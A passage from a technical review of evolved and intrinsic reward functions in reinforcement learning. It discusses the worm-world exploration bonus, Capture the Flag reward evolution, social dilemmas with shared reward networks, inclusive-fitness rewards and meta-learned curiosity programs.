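| Being satiated, after eating | 0.147, plus any exploration bonus |

An agent that keeps stepping in and out of one corridor earns a bonus of about 0.49 per step, while one that tours all three can earn nearly twice as much. The difference outweighs the agent's mistaken expectation of finding another worm in the same place. The bonus also never runs out, because it builds up again for each corridor while the agent is away. In most reinforcement learning, the agent explores less once it knows its environment, but here it has to search all its life because the worm keeps moving.

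Eating earns less than repeating an action after two steps, yet the agent needs that small reward. Suppose it finds a worm at a corridor's end, where it last ate 20 steps ago. The exploration bonus for eating is 0.94. The agent rarely walks away from a worm, so perhaps it last did that here 200 steps ago, which makes the bonus for walking away 0.98. With the bonus alone it would tend to leave the worm for the sake of variety. The additional 0.147 makes eating the better choice. (This compares only the immediate rewards, whereas the real agent also plans ahead.)

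The gap between 408.7 worms and 1.09 overstates the winning reward's advantage, since a planner that took even an occasional random step would not stay stuck for life. A fairer comparison is with the best any agent could do without seeing the worm. After a meal, the best route goes first to one of the other two corridors and, if that is empty, to the last one. This takes an average of 7⅔ moves plus one step to eat, which allows about 115 worms in 1,000 steps.

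Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, ran such an agent. It learns a model that keeps track of which corridors it has checked since its last meal. They repeated the experiment with lives of 200,000 steps:

| Agent | Worms per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Planner with the fitness-based reward | 0.009 |
| Random agent | 6.0 |
| Planner with the best reward | 74.5 |
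| Agent that remembers where it has looked | 115.3 |

The exploration bonus therefore achieves about two-thirds of what memory would. Part of the shortfall may come from the bonus itself, which also rewards the agent for walking into walls or trying to eat where there is no worm. In the shorter lives, the same reward produced only 41 worms per 1,000 steps, so the agent apparently keeps improving well after its first 10,000 steps. With the fitness-based reward, a life 20 times as long raised the average only from 1.1 worms to 1.7.

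### When the advantage disappears

In another experiment, Sorg and colleagues made the worm visible from everywhere and limited how far ahead the agent could plan. An agent with a planning depth of 3 considers only what can happen in its next three steps. If the worm is farther away than that, every plan has a value of 0 under the fitness-based reward and the agent moves at random. With the exploration bonus, it searches the grid systematically until the worm comes within range.

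They found the best weights separately for each planning depth from 0 to 9. At depth 0 the agent doesn't use its reward, so no reward can help. At depth 8 or more the fitness-based reward produced the best behaviour, because eight steps are enough for the longest trip in this grid, which takes six moves, one step to eat and one on which the agent is satiated and receives the reward. The best weights helped at the depths in between, sometimes as much as planning two or more additional steps ahead would have. For example, an agent with the best reward might do as well at depth 3 as an agent with the fitness-based reward at depth 5.

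Sorg and colleagues conjectured that an unbounded agent, one with no limits on its computation or its design, would gain nothing from a separate reward. For an agent that is unbounded in the fullest sense, this follows in one line. Suppose it knows the distribution of environments it may be born into, plans perfectly, and weighs later rewards exactly as fitness does. Given the fitness-based reward, it will choose the best of all possible policies $\pi$, so

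$$J(r_F)=\max_{\pi}\mathbb{E}[F]\ \ge\ J(r^{*}).$$

The first section gives the opposite inequality, $J(r^{*})\ge J(r_F)$, so the two values must be equal. If a different reward does better than $r_F$, the agent must be falling short of the best policy somewhere.

An exploration bonus is therefore not useful just because an agent can see only part of its surroundings. The agent with a memory of its search could not see the worm from a distance either, but it chose where to look by planning. The bonus helped the other agent because its model left out what it had already seen.

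### Different limits, different rewards

If intrinsic rewards compensate for an agent's limits, agents with different limits should need different rewards. Two of Sorg and colleagues' experiments support this. In the Dark Room world, the agent always sees the worm, but it can't tell apart the two squares of a dark room in the middle. It enters and leaves the room on the same side, expecting that it will sometimes come out on the other. In the Windy world, a fan blows the agent away from the worm, and the agent's model can't represent the connection between the wind and the worm's position. The agent keeps trying to push past the fan when a detour would be quicker.

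Here the search could combine three terms: a reward for eating, a reward or penalty for entering situations that the agent's model predicts badly, and a temporary reward for actions the agent has rarely tried. Moves failed at random one time in ten. The second term used a running average of the prediction errors, in which chance errors tend to cancel out, to distinguish these random failures from a faulty model.

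The best reward in the Dark Room had weights of 0.267 for eating, −0.963 for badly predicted situations and 0.047 for rarely tried actions. It is largely a penalty for going where the agent's model fails. The small third term was there because a newborn agent predicts everything badly, and without it might avoid the very experience it needs. The number of worms per 1,000 steps was:

| Reward | Dark Room | Windy |
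|---|---|---|
| Fitness-based | 13.8 | 33.5 |
| Best reward from Dark Room | 89.5 | 78.2 |
| Best reward from Windy | 89.6 | 80.6 |
| Best route around the obstacle | 90.3 | 82.6 |

Each world's best reward worked almost as well in the other. The two worlds are similar, but they have different obstacles and the same agent, so the reward seems to fit the agent's weakness more than either obstacle.

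A fifth experiment used the acrobot, a standard test in which a two-part arm has to swing its tip above a line. A Q-learning agent divided the arm's possible positions and speeds into bins and learned values for them. A reward for the height of the tip helped at every bin size except the largest, which was too coarse for the agent to use the reward. Refining the bins often helped less than improving the reward.

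For all these rewards, Sorg and colleagues chose terms that they expected to counter each limit, so the search only had to set the weights. In his dissertation, *The Optimal Reward Problem* (2011), Sorg derived the term in one case instead of guessing it. An agent that keeps track of its uncertainty but lacks the computation to plan with it gets a bonus in proportion to that uncertainty, and he proved that it then explores efficiently. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (2010), by Sorg and two colleagues, showed that an agent can adjust its reward during its own life.

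*Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) recalculates the reward as the learner's behaviour changes. In one example, the learner starts by choosing actions at random, and the reward penalises a single very bad action. Once the learner stops taking that action, the reward penalises the next one as well. This method requires knowing in advance which actions are bad, whereas evolution selects reward functions only through the results of whole lives.

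### Why evolution might leave the fault in place

A designer who knows that an agent's memory is poor could improve the memory instead of changing the agent's reward. *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (2014), a survey, mentions later work on a related choice, whether an agent with limited computing time should use it to improve its reward or to plan its next actions. In evolution, too, there must be some reason for a change in what an animal wants when its understanding could improve instead.

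Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, argue that natural selection can change an animal's wants much more easily than it can build in knowledge. A mutation that makes an animal like carrots slightly more is a small step, and selection can act on its results however complicated the reasons for them are. Building in knowledge of vitamin A and all its effects on the body would take a far larger change. The animal also couldn't learn by trial and error which nutrients lead to healthy births in time to use that knowledge.

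Their model has one decision. An agent may accept an option, such as food, or reject it, and afterwards it either succeeds in surviving to reproduce or fails. Let $\Delta$ be the true difference that accepting makes to the chance of success, and $\delta$ the agent's estimate of it. Success is worth 1 to the agent, and the act of eating is worth $y$ in itself, so it accepts whenever $y+\delta>0$. Samuelson and Swinkels prove that the fittest value of $y$ satisfies

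$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta\mid\delta=-y]=0.$$

The agent should be undecided exactly when its information, properly interpreted, favours neither choice. If it interprets its information correctly, the best $y$ is 0, meaning it should care only about success. If it misinterprets the information, a liking for the act itself can correct the error.

The correction $y$ has to be right for close decisions, which can differ greatly from typical ones. Suppose that when an agent estimates the benefit of eating as $\delta$, the true benefit averages $0.1+0.5\,\delta$. An estimate of 0.6 is too optimistic, because the true benefit is then 0.4, and if most of the agent's estimates are about that high, it overrates eating on average. But when it thinks that eating makes no difference, eating raises its chances by 0.1. The best $y$ is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, so evolution should make this agent like eating even though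 it already overrates the benefits. If its estimates carried less information, with 0.1 in place of 0.5, the best $y$ would be 1 and the agent would practically always eat. Samuelson and Swinkels compare this to the urge to blink, which we can resist for only a few seconds.

The reward for an act should thus reflect the part of its value that the agent fails to account for, so an important act may need no reward. In their example, courtship needs none if the animal enjoys sex and knows how courtship leads to it. The same reasoning fits the worm world, where only eating counts but the planner accounts for its value fairly well. The planner fails to account for the value of looking elsewhere, and this received almost all the weight in the reward.

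Samuelson and Swinkels also argue in reverse, taking the many things people enjoy for their own sake as a sign that people process information imperfectly. This inference is less secure because it assumes that evolution has brought human tastes close to the best available.

### Rewards that depend on expectations

Samuelson and Swinkels derive one further oddity. The best reward for eating a steak may depend on whether the steak is in front of the agent, and an uneaten steak within reach may lower its satisfaction. In *The evolution of decision and experienced utility*, Robson and Samuelson (2011) study agents whose rewards depend on their past experience. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, tested rewards of this relative kind in learning agents. Their reward function is

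$$f=w_1\,r+w_2\,\big[r-Q(s,a)\big]+w_3\,(r-\rho),$$

where $r$ is the task reward. The second term compares it with the agent's current estimate for that action, and the third with a fixed aspiration level $\rho$. A Q-learning agent lived in a 7 by 7 grid, where each step at the food earned a task reward of 1. Dubey and colleagues tried 1,330 combinations of weights, with a range of aspiration levels, and judged them by the total task reward over a life:

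| World | Task reward only | Comparison only | Expectation and comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent can stay at the food | 1,322 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Agent moves to a random square after each visit | 383 | 772 | 757 |
| Food changes place every 1,250 steps | 840 | 2,669 | 2,846 |

When the agent compares its reward with an aspiration level, every square without food earns a negative reward, so untried squares look better, as they did with the negative baseline in Hungry-Thirsty. Comparison also helps the agent give up on the old location when the food moves. In a simplified version with four squares, the food's estimated value settled at 100 for an agent with the task reward alone and at 5 for one with an aspiration level of 0.95. The second agent's estimate therefore had much less far to fall before other squares looked better.

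With a fixed aspiration level $\rho$ and a life that runs without restarts, comparison is mathematically the same as optimistic initial values. Subtracting $\rho$ at every step has the same effect as raising every initial estimate by $\rho/(1-\gamma)$, which is $100\rho$ at the discount factor of 0.99 that Dubey and colleagues used. They concluded from a separate test that comparison can't be reduced to optimistic initial values, but this may be because the initial values they tested were smaller than $100\rho$. Higher initial estimates can still matter late in life because estimates change only where the agent goes, so places it has rarely visited remain attractive.

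The expectation term has no such equivalent, because it changes as the agent learns. It was most useful in a larger, 13-by-13 grid, where food was harder to reach and each visit to it sent the agent to a random square. In a simplified version, each visit returned the agent to its starting area. With comparison alone, the agent passed through that area so often that the area's value sank very low, and the agent began to avoid the food that led there. From the square next to the food, it took three steps to reach it instead of one. An agent that also had the expectation term learned to expect little of the starting area, so it was no longer disappointed by returning there and kept eating.

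Dubey and colleagues suggest that such rewards may have evolved "regardless of the agent's constraints", because they speed up learning. But they tested a limited learner, chosen partly to see whether relative rewards could make up for its weaknesses. They also had agents choose repeatedly among ten options with uncertain payoffs. When the payoffs stayed the same, an algorithm called UCB, which tracks how thoroughly it has tried each option, earned 4,876. The best agents with a fixed aspiration level earned 4,649, and the best with a changing one earned 4,796. An agent with the task reward alone earned 4,384, so a better method of exploring raised earnings more than a better reward did. After a sudden change in the payoffs, the agents with aspirations did better than UCB, which is designed for payoffs that never change.

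### Short lives and changing worlds

A short life or a changing world doesn't by itself make another reward better than the fitness-based one; these conditions matter because real learners are slow. A perfect planner with the fitness-based reward would make the best possible use of a short life, including the right amount of exploration. It would do the same in a changing world if it knew how that world tends to change. Singh and colleagues nevertheless count a short life among the limits that intrinsic reward makes up for.

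How much an agent's limits matter depends on whether more experience would correct them. In a stable world, Q-learning gradually corrects its poor first estimates, which fits Booth and colleagues' finding that the best reward for Q-learning agents with longer to learn ignored thirst. But a short life ends before the estimates are good enough, and a change in the world makes some of what the agent has learned out of date. More time hardly helps the planner in the worm world, because its mistake is in what it counts as a state, so it needs the exploration bonus for its whole life.

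An animal also learns poorly when it has too little experience. According to Samuelson and Swinkels, the economist Arthur Robson argued in 2001 that an animal in an unfamiliar environment has to learn which foods are good for it. It has too few offspring to learn this from them, but a taste for certain nutrients gives it feedback at every meal.

Some dangers can kill an agent before it learns to avoid them. Samuelson and Swinkels imagine a swamp with poisonous snakes, where each crossing carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal bite and otherwise gives no sign of danger. They compare it with a poisonous mushroom that kills 2 in 1,000 of those who eat it and makes the rest sick. Someone who crosses the swamp 1,000 times has a 63% chance of dying there. Someone who survives the mushroom avoids it after being sick, so the total risk from mushrooms stays at 0.2%. An inborn fear of snakes is therefore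 worth more than an inborn fear of mushrooms, although eating the mushroom once is twice as dangerous as crossing the swamp once.

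## Evolved rewards in team games and social dilemmas (2018 to 2021, and since)

The boxes world and the worm world each contained a single agent, and nothing in either world adapted to what that agent learned. When several agents learn together, each is part of the others' environment, so a reward that works well among peaceful neighbours may fail once those neighbours learn to attack. With more than one agent, the designer must also choose whose success the outer search counts as fitness.

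### Winning as fitness, game events as reward

In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018), Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues evolved rewards for agents that play Capture the Flag in the video game Quake III Arena. *Science* published a later version in 2019. Players score by taking the flag from the other team's base and carrying it back to their own. They can tag opponents to send them back to their base. The team with more captures after five minutes wins. The agents see only the screen, and the map changes from game to game.

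The result of a game is a very uninformative reward here, because each player takes 4,500 actions and then learns only whether its team won, lost or drew. When Jaderberg and colleagues trained an agent on this result alone, it learned nothing.

They therefore used winning only as the fitness in the outer search. The agents learned from 13 kinds of game event, such as picking up a flag, tagging an opponent or seeing the other team score. Each agent had its own table of weights that set its reward for each event.

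The designers decided in advance which events were good and which were bad. Every weight started with the appropriate sign and a random size between 0.1 and 10, and mutations changed it by 20% at a time, so it could never change sign. The search could adjust how much a capture counted relative to a tag, but it could not leave an apparently good event unrewarded or penalise it, even if that would have worked better.

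### Population-based training

The outer search was population-based training, which evolves a group of agents while they are still learning. It works like this:

1. The agents play with and against others of similar skill, and each learns from its own rewards.
2. From time to time, the program picks two agents and uses their Elo ratings, a measure of skill borrowed from chess, to estimate how often a team of one would beat a team of the other.
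3. If the gap is large enough, the weaker agent copies the stronger one's neural network, reward weights and learning settings.
4. Each copied weight or setting has a small chance of a mutation. The agent then plays 1,000 games before it can mutate again, so that it has time to learn from the change.

Jaderberg and colleagues trained 30 agents in this way, each for about 450,000 games.

In Singh and colleagues' experiments, every life began with nothing learned, whereas here a copy inherits everything the stronger agent has learned. This saves a great deal of computation but makes the evolved rewards harder to interpret, because a set of reward weights can spread by coming with a strong network, even if it is not especially good for training a new one. The weights also keep changing during training, so the search produces a sequence of reward functions rather than one for a whole life.

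Early in training, the agents had a large reward weight for picking up the opponents' flag. That weight later fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for a capture by the other team both doubled. The agents also defended their home base more often towards the end. They may have needed less encouragement to pick up flags once they knew how, or defence may have become more important because their opponents had learned to score. The agents and their opponents improved at the same time, so the experiment can't separate these explanations. The second explanation couldn't apply in a world with one agent, where the environment does not improve along with the learner.

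Jaderberg and colleagues noted that such a population was hard to keep diverse, because weaker agents keep turning into copies of stronger ones. *Habitats* (2026) addresses this problem by having a language model plan each new generation of reward functions, using a report on how well the agents perform and how varied their behaviour is.

### What the evolved reward added

The trained agents played much better than people. Synced (2019), a technology news site, gives their Elo rating as 1,600, compared with 1,300 for strong human players and 1,050 for average ones. In this version of Elo, team-mates' ratings are added together, so two agents lead two strong humans by 600 points and should win about 97% of games. Fast reactions were only part of the agents' advantage. *Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg et al., 2019) reports that strong humans won only 21% of games against agents that saw everything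 267 milliseconds late.

The best agent trained with Quake's standard points system did not reach the level of strong human players. It also learned by playing against itself instead of in a population, and it lacked a memory system that works at two speeds, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the evolved reward.

Jaderberg and colleagues also trained agents that differed only in their reward, and tested them in a version of the game without opponents. These were the average numbers of flags per match:

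| Agent | Flags |
|---|---|
| Self-play, standard points | 9 |
| Population, standard points | 14 |
| Population, evolved reward | 23 |
| Population, evolved reward and two-speed memory | 37 |

Replacing the evolved reward with standard points reduces the score from 23 to 14. The two-speed memory made a difference of similar size.

Even this comparison may overstate what the search achieved. The standard system gives 6 points for a capture, 5 for a team-mate's capture, 1 or 2 for each of four other events, and nothing for the remaining seven, which include being tagged and conceding a capture. The evolved reward started with a weight for all 13 events, so some of the gain may come from rewarding and penalising more events rather than from finding the right size for each weight. An agent with a fixed weight of 1 or −1 for every event would have helped to show how much the search contributed,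 but Jaderberg and colleagues did not include one.

### One game, three kinds of success

Muszyński, Hofmann and Wang (2021), in *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution*, kept the game and the learner the same and changed the fitness function. Their agent controlled the right-hand paddle in Pong, a tennis-like video game. Fitness was the number of points won, the number lost, or the length of the rallies (which they called cooperation).

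At each step, the agent's reward depended on which of three regions of the screen the ball was in: behind the opponent's paddle, between the paddles, or behind the agent's own paddle. Each region had a reward of 0 or 1, which allows eight reward functions. The code 110, for example, rewards the agent while the ball is in either of the first two regions. The search repeatedly trained an agent on each remaining candidate for another million steps, tested it, and eliminated the worst for each goal.

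The search chose 100, the obvious reward, when the goal was to win, and 000, which gives no reward, when the goal was to lose. The choice of 000 means little, because an agent that learned nothing lost nearly every point and several other reward functions did equally well.

For cooperation, it chose 110, which rewards the agent for winning points as well as for keeping the ball in play. Muszyński and colleagues found this surprising. Their scores suggest that the choice depended on when the rewards were compared, although they described the results as not very sensitive to choices made along the way. The final comparison came after 8 million steps, when 110 was ahead of the more obvious 010, which rewards only keeping the ball in play, by 253 to 181. At both 7 and 9 million steps, 010 was ahead. Averaged over the whole of training, rallies were equally long with both rewards.

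The other paddle did not evolve, so "cooperation" here did not depend on a second learner. Cooperating also did not lower the agent's fitness, because fitness measured only how long rallies lasted.

### Why individual selection fails in a social dilemma

In a social dilemma, each individual does better by acting selfishly, but everyone does worse if all of them do so. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, studied two such games, each with five players who collect apples:

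- In Cleanup, waste builds up in a body of water away from the apples. The more waste there is, the more slowly apples grow, and beyond a certain point none grow at all. Cleaning earns nothing, and a player has to leave the apples to do it.
- In Harvest, apples grow back faster where there are other apples nearby, and never grow back where none are left. A player who picks quickly gets more now, but the group gets less in total.

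Agents that were rewarded only for their own apples did badly in both games. They ended up with almost no apples in Cleanup, and in Harvest they picked everything as fast as they could and got about 400 in total.

Although the earlier searches found intrinsic rewards for useful activities with no immediate benefit, an evolved reward may not solve the problem here, because the benefit of cleaning goes mostly to other players. Suppose one player's cleaning produces ten more apples, which the five players share equally, but the cleaner could have picked four apples in the meantime. The group gains six apples, while the cleaner gets only two in place of the four it could have picked. An agent with a reward for cleaning therefore ends up with two fewer apples than it would have had without that reward, whatever the others do. If fitness is an agent's own apples and the program chooses co-players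 at random, selection removes the reward for cleaning, even though a group in which everyone had it would do much better.

This can change if agents with the same reward tend to meet. Let $h$ be the amount by which having the reward for cleaning raises the chance that any given co-player has it too. An agent with the reward then has, on average, $4h$ more cleaners among its four co-players, and gets two apples from each. Its overall advantage is

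$$2\times4h-2=8h-2,$$

which is positive when $h$ is above 1/4. With random co-players $h$ is 0, and if everyone in a game always has the same reward it is 1.

### A reward network shared by the group

Wang and colleagues gave each agent an intrinsic reward in addition to its reward for collecting apples. A small neural network calculated the intrinsic reward from the number of apples each of the five players had collected, with recent apples counting for more. The network's weights evolved, so other players' success could come to raise an agent's intrinsic reward, lower it or leave it unchanged.

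The researchers first gave each of 50 agents its own reward network and used the agent's own score as its fitness. They then tried grouping agents for play by how much they had recently cooperated. Cooperation meant spending time cleaning in Cleanup and collecting fewer apples than the average player in Harvest.

Finally, they evolved the reward networks as a separate population. In each game, the program drew one reward network and gave it to all five players, whose policies still differed. A policy's fitness was its own player's score, while the reward network's fitness was the group's total score.

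| Reward network | Co-players | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random | Near 0 | About 400 |
| None | Sorted by cooperation | No better | No better |
| One per agent | Random | No better | Moderately better |
| One per agent | Sorted by cooperation | Very high | Very high |
| Shared by the group | Random | Very high | Very high |

Sorting alone didn't help, because without a social reward the agents had no reason to learn to cooperate. The individual reward networks needed sorting to work well. The shared network did as well as the sorted agents, and as well as a hand-written reward meant to make agents dislike inequality. The shared network also didn't require anyone to identify the cooperative agents beforehand, which would be difficult in most games.

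Giving all the players in a game the same reward network is enough to make selection act on the group's total. The average score of the agents that use the network is then the group's total divided by five, so ranking reward networks by their users' individual success would give the same order as ranking them by group success. In the formula above, sharing sets $h$ to 1.

Because the reward networks evolved separately, each had to work with many different policies. This also made a reward less likely to spread because of the policy it came with, as could happen in Capture the Flag.

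The two games produced different social rewards. In Cleanup, one of the network's two main weights evolved to nearly 0, leaving a simple reward for other players' success. In Harvest, both weights were large and had opposite signs. Wang and colleagues suggest that this more complicated reward kept the players from picking too many apples. A network with weights like these can reward the group's success up to a point and then reduce the reward as the group takes more. Simply rewarding other players' success would suit Harvest less well, because a player's success now may mean fewer apples for everyone later.

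They also tried a reward based on what the other players expected to receive in the future. This worked less well and was less stable, probably because the expectations meant little until the agents had learned to predict their own rewards. Agents with this reward tagged each other more in Harvest, where a tagged player loses 50 points.

The designers still chose the level of selection, and the agents had perfect information about one another's rewards. Wang and colleagues compare the shared network to a cultural norm, which can spread when groups that hold it do well. The experiment shows what such a norm could achieve once everyone in a group has it, but not how it could become common in a group where most people lack it.

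### Rewarding agents for the success of their genes

Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, proposed removing the outer search. Singh and colleagues' optimal reward function assumes a fixed distribution of environments, but an agent's environment changes as other agents learn and evolve. Abrantes and colleagues argued that the evolution of rewards then has no fixed point to converge to. They instead rewarded every agent for the survival of its genes, whichever agents carried them.

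At each step, agent $i$ receives

$$r^i=\sum_{j}k(g^i,g^j),$$

where the sum covers every living agent $j$, including $i$ itself, and $k$ is the fraction of their genes that match. An agent that shares half its genes with one relative and none with anyone else gets 1.5 while both are alive. When an agent dies, it receives a final reward for the copies of its genes expected to survive it, with later copies counting for less.

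They tested this in a grid world where agents gather food, reproduce and attack one another. In the version without sexual reproduction, all members of a family have identical genes. The agents first learned to attack everyone, and as families grew, they increasingly attacked their own relatives. They later learned to recognise and spare relatives. Eventually, old agents that could no longer reproduce let younger relatives kill them and take some of their food. The final reward explains this behaviour, since an old agent's genes may do better if a fertile relative has the food.

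The reward used by Abrantes and colleagues is close to a fitness-based reward that counts relatives' success as part of fitness, so no separate motive is left to evolve. But the earlier experiments showed that a reward can match fitness exactly and still be hard to learn from. Abrantes and colleagues state that their reward is always consistent with fitness but is not guaranteed to be the best one for a learner. For some of their results, they used a version with more frequent feedback to speed up training.

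They compared their method with CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm that searches directly for a policy's weights. Their agents formed larger populations and quickly drove the CMA-ES families to extinction when the two shared a world. But CMA-ES was not designed for worlds where competitors also learn. None of the agents in the comparison had an evolved reward, so the result can't show whether evolution would have found one that was easier to learn from.

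Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, examined a similar reward in the prisoner's dilemma. A player who cooperates pays a cost $c$ to give the other a benefit $b$. If the other player's payoff counts in proportion to their genetic similarity $h$, cooperation raises a player's reward when

$$hb>c.$$

This is Hamilton's rule, a standard result in biology about when helping relatives can evolve. The same rule applies to the apple example, where the cleaner loses a net two apples and the others gain eight in total.

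Rosseau and colleagues tested 64 learning agents, one for each combination of six two-valued genes. The agents cooperated with opponents that were similar enough and defected against the rest. With ordinary rewards, they all defected. Since the agents optimized only their immediate reward, this result follows almost directly from the reward formula. Cooperation also increased when agents could not tell opponents apart but played mostly with relatives.

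Such rewards allow relationships that fixed teams rule out. If A shares 60% of its genes with B and with C, but B and C share only 20% with each other, A may cooperate with both while B and C fight. Rosseau and colleagues argue that the 2020 experiments did not clearly produce such relationships, and propose looking for them in a larger world with limited food.

### When both sides' rewards evolve

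In *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, Kanagawa and Doya (2025) let the rewards of two species evolve together. Each simulated animal inherits four reward weights, for eating, moving, seeing prey and seeing predators, but no learned behaviour. As in Kanagawa and Doya's earlier work on food, animals with more energy are more likely to survive and reproduce.

Prey often evolved a negative reward for seeing predators, which resembles fear. But in two of the five main runs, most prey evolved a positive reward for seeing predators, along with a strongly positive reward for seeing other prey. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that living in groups had made individual escape less necessary. In the same two runs, the predators' reward for seeing prey stayed near zero, perhaps because predators don't need to chase prey that approach them. In the other runs, predators generally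 evolved a positive reward for seeing prey. So the reward that helps a predator seems to depend on the reward its prey have evolved.

Different rewards could also coexist within a species. In one run, the prey split into two lineages after about 5 million steps. One lived in larger groups, while the other was more solitary and turned away from predators more strongly. The solitary lineage outnumbered the other after 8 million steps. A search that returns only the best reward would miss such a mixture.

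In all five runs, the animals evolved a positive reward for seeing stationary pits rather than a fear of them, although falling into one drained ten units of energy. Food tended to accumulate around the pits because so many animals stayed away or died there, which made the area worth the risk. The pits also did not hunt or multiply, and a well-fed animal could survive several falls.

The predators faced a dilemma much like the one in Harvest, because they could eat their prey faster than the prey reproduced. When Kanagawa and Doya gave predators larger mouths, which made hunting easier, the predators' reward for eating became negative in most of the runs. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that this restraint may have kept the prey from collapsing. In a sixth run, predators with high rewards for eating and for seeing prey died out after the number of prey fell suddenly.

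But restraint that protects the prey benefits every predator, including greedy ones. Individual selection should therefore still favour greed unless restrained predators mostly share their hunting grounds with other restrained predators. Another possibility is that large-mouthed predators caught enough prey by accident that they no longer needed a reward for eating. Comparing restrained and greedy predators within the same population would help distinguish these explanations.

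## Searches that also find when to stop exploring (2018 to 2020, and since)

Most of the searches described so far gave an agent one reward function for life. An agent whose food stays in one place has little reason to keep exploring once it has found it, but a fixed exploration bonus may keep it exploring anyway. Between 2018 and 2020, three groups of deep-learning researchers fixed less of the mix of intrinsic and extrinsic reward in advance. One searched for a formula that combines intrinsic reward with the task reward, another evolved formulas that replaced the task reward, and a third learned the reward by gradients instead of evolution.

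### Searching for curiosity programs

Alet, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-learning curiosity algorithms*, started from the hypothesis that curiosity evolved because it makes animals explore early in life, when what they find can still help them. Their agent learns by PPO from the output of two short programs, rather than directly from the task reward. The first program computes an intrinsic reward from what has just happened. The second, the reward combiner, mixes this with the task reward and can take the agent's age into account.

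Niekum's PushGP programs did arithmetic on a few inputs, but the later programs can contain neural networks that keep learning during the agent's life. Random network distillation, an earlier, hand-designed method, shows why this is useful. It feeds each state the agent visits to two networks. One has random weights that never change, and the other learns to copy its output. The intrinsic reward is the difference between the two outputs. Because the second network trains on the states the agent visits, its weights serve as a memory of where the agent has been, and the reward is small in familiar places and large in new ones.

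Alet and colleagues allowed at most seven operations per program. They discarded duplicates, which they found by feeding programs the same made-up data and comparing the outputs. They also discarded programs whose networks could succeed without looking at the data, for example by learning to output 0 every time. About 52,000 programs remained. Testing tens of thousands of programs in the slowest environments would have taken decades of computing, so they saved time in three ways:

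1. They first tested programs in a small grid world where a life lasted 2,500 steps. The score was the number of different squares the agent visited.
2. They predicted the score of each untested program from the ten most similar programs they had tested, judging similarity by how often a program used each operation. Nine times out of ten they ran the program with the best prediction next, and otherwise a random one.
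3. They stopped a run early if its score fell clearly below those of the best programs so far.

The correlation between predicted and actual scores was only 0.54. Even so, the researchers estimated that trying half the programs in order of predicted score would find 88% of the top 1%, so they stopped after 26,000 programs. The search took the equivalent of 13 days on one graphics processor.

The best program has only five operations. It trains a network to guess the agent's last action from the state that followed, and gives a high reward when the network's guesses for the old and new states differ. The network learns to imitate the agent's policy, so the agent earns the most reward by moving between states in which it would act differently. Of the top 16 programs, 13 were variants of this one. The other three were variants of a program so intricate that the researchers needed time to work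 out what it did, according to MIT CSAIL's *Automating the search for entirely new “curiosity” algorithms*.

Fitness in this first stage measured exploration itself, so the search could find good ways to explore but could not show whether exploring is worthwhile or how long it should last.

### The reward combiner

Alet and colleagues searched for the combiner in lunar lander, a simulated landing task with its own reward. They paired about 2,500 candidates, each with at most five operations, with one intrinsic reward program from an earlier search. The best combiner was

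$$\hat r_t=\frac{(1+i_t-t/T)\,i_t+(t/T)\,r_t}{1+i_t},$$

where $i_t$ is the intrinsic reward at step $t$, $r_t$ is the task reward, $T$ is the length of the agent's life and $\hat r_t$ is the reward the agent learns from. The formula is easier to read as a weighted average:

$$\hat r_t=\lambda_t\, i_t+(1-\lambda_t)\,r_t,\qquad \lambda_t=1-\frac{t/T}{1+i_t}.$$

This is the weighted sum that Yu and colleagues describe as common in deep learning, except that the weight $\lambda_t$ changes during the agent's life. At the start, $t/T$ is 0 and $\lambda_t$ is 1, so the agent learns from intrinsic reward alone. Halfway through, $\lambda_t$ is $1-0.5/(1+i_t)$. At the end, it is $i_t/(1+i_t)$, which is close to 0 when the intrinsic reward is small. The next table lists values of $\lambda_t$ for an intrinsic reward of 0.1 and, in the last column, for an unusually large one.

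| Point in life | Weight on intrinsic reward ($i=0.1$) | Reward if task gives 0 | Reward if task gives 1 | Weight on intrinsic reward ($i=1$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Middle | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| End | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.50 |

Success at the task adds nothing to the agent's reward at the start, but by the end it is worth about a hundred times as much as an ordinary step. The last column shows that a very surprising event can still earn a reward comparable to task success late in the agent's life. With a program such as random network distillation, exploration also fades because the intrinsic reward shrinks as the agent becomes familiar with its environment.

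Adding the two rewards takes one operation, so that was presumably among the candidates and did worse. This is evidence for exploring first, but it comes from one task and one intrinsic reward program. The designers also supplied the agent's age as a fraction of its lifespan, which can't be calculated unless the lifespan is known in advance. And ignoring the task at first is acceptable only if early failures do little harm, as in lunar lander, where the agent can try again after a crash.

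### How well the programs transferred

Alet and colleagues then kept the combiner fixed and tested the 2,000 best curiosity programs from the grid world on lunar lander and acrobot. These tasks differ from the grid world in almost every respect. The agent receives a list of numbers instead of an image, and a life lasts 37,500 or 50,000 steps. Yet more than 90% of the programs that had explored significantly well in the grid world also did well in each new task.

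The 16 best programs were also tested on two simulated robots, a one-legged hopper and a four-legged "ant", over lifetimes of 500,000 steps. The ranges below are one-standard-deviation confidence intervals for the average reward per episode.

| Source of intrinsic reward | Ant | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Constant or random numbers | −95 to −40 | 319 to 525 |
| Programs found by the search | 68 to 80 | 589 to 651 |
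| Three methods designed by people | 67 to 99 | 628 to 693 |

The search therefore matched but did not beat human designers on robots it had never used. We can learn little about the combiner from these results, because every agent in the table used it, including those in the first row. For the agent with a constant intrinsic reward of 0, the formula reduces to $(t/T)\,r_t$, so even that agent learned from a task reward that started at zero and grew with age. No agent in the comparison received the full task reward from the start.

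### Formulas that replace the task reward

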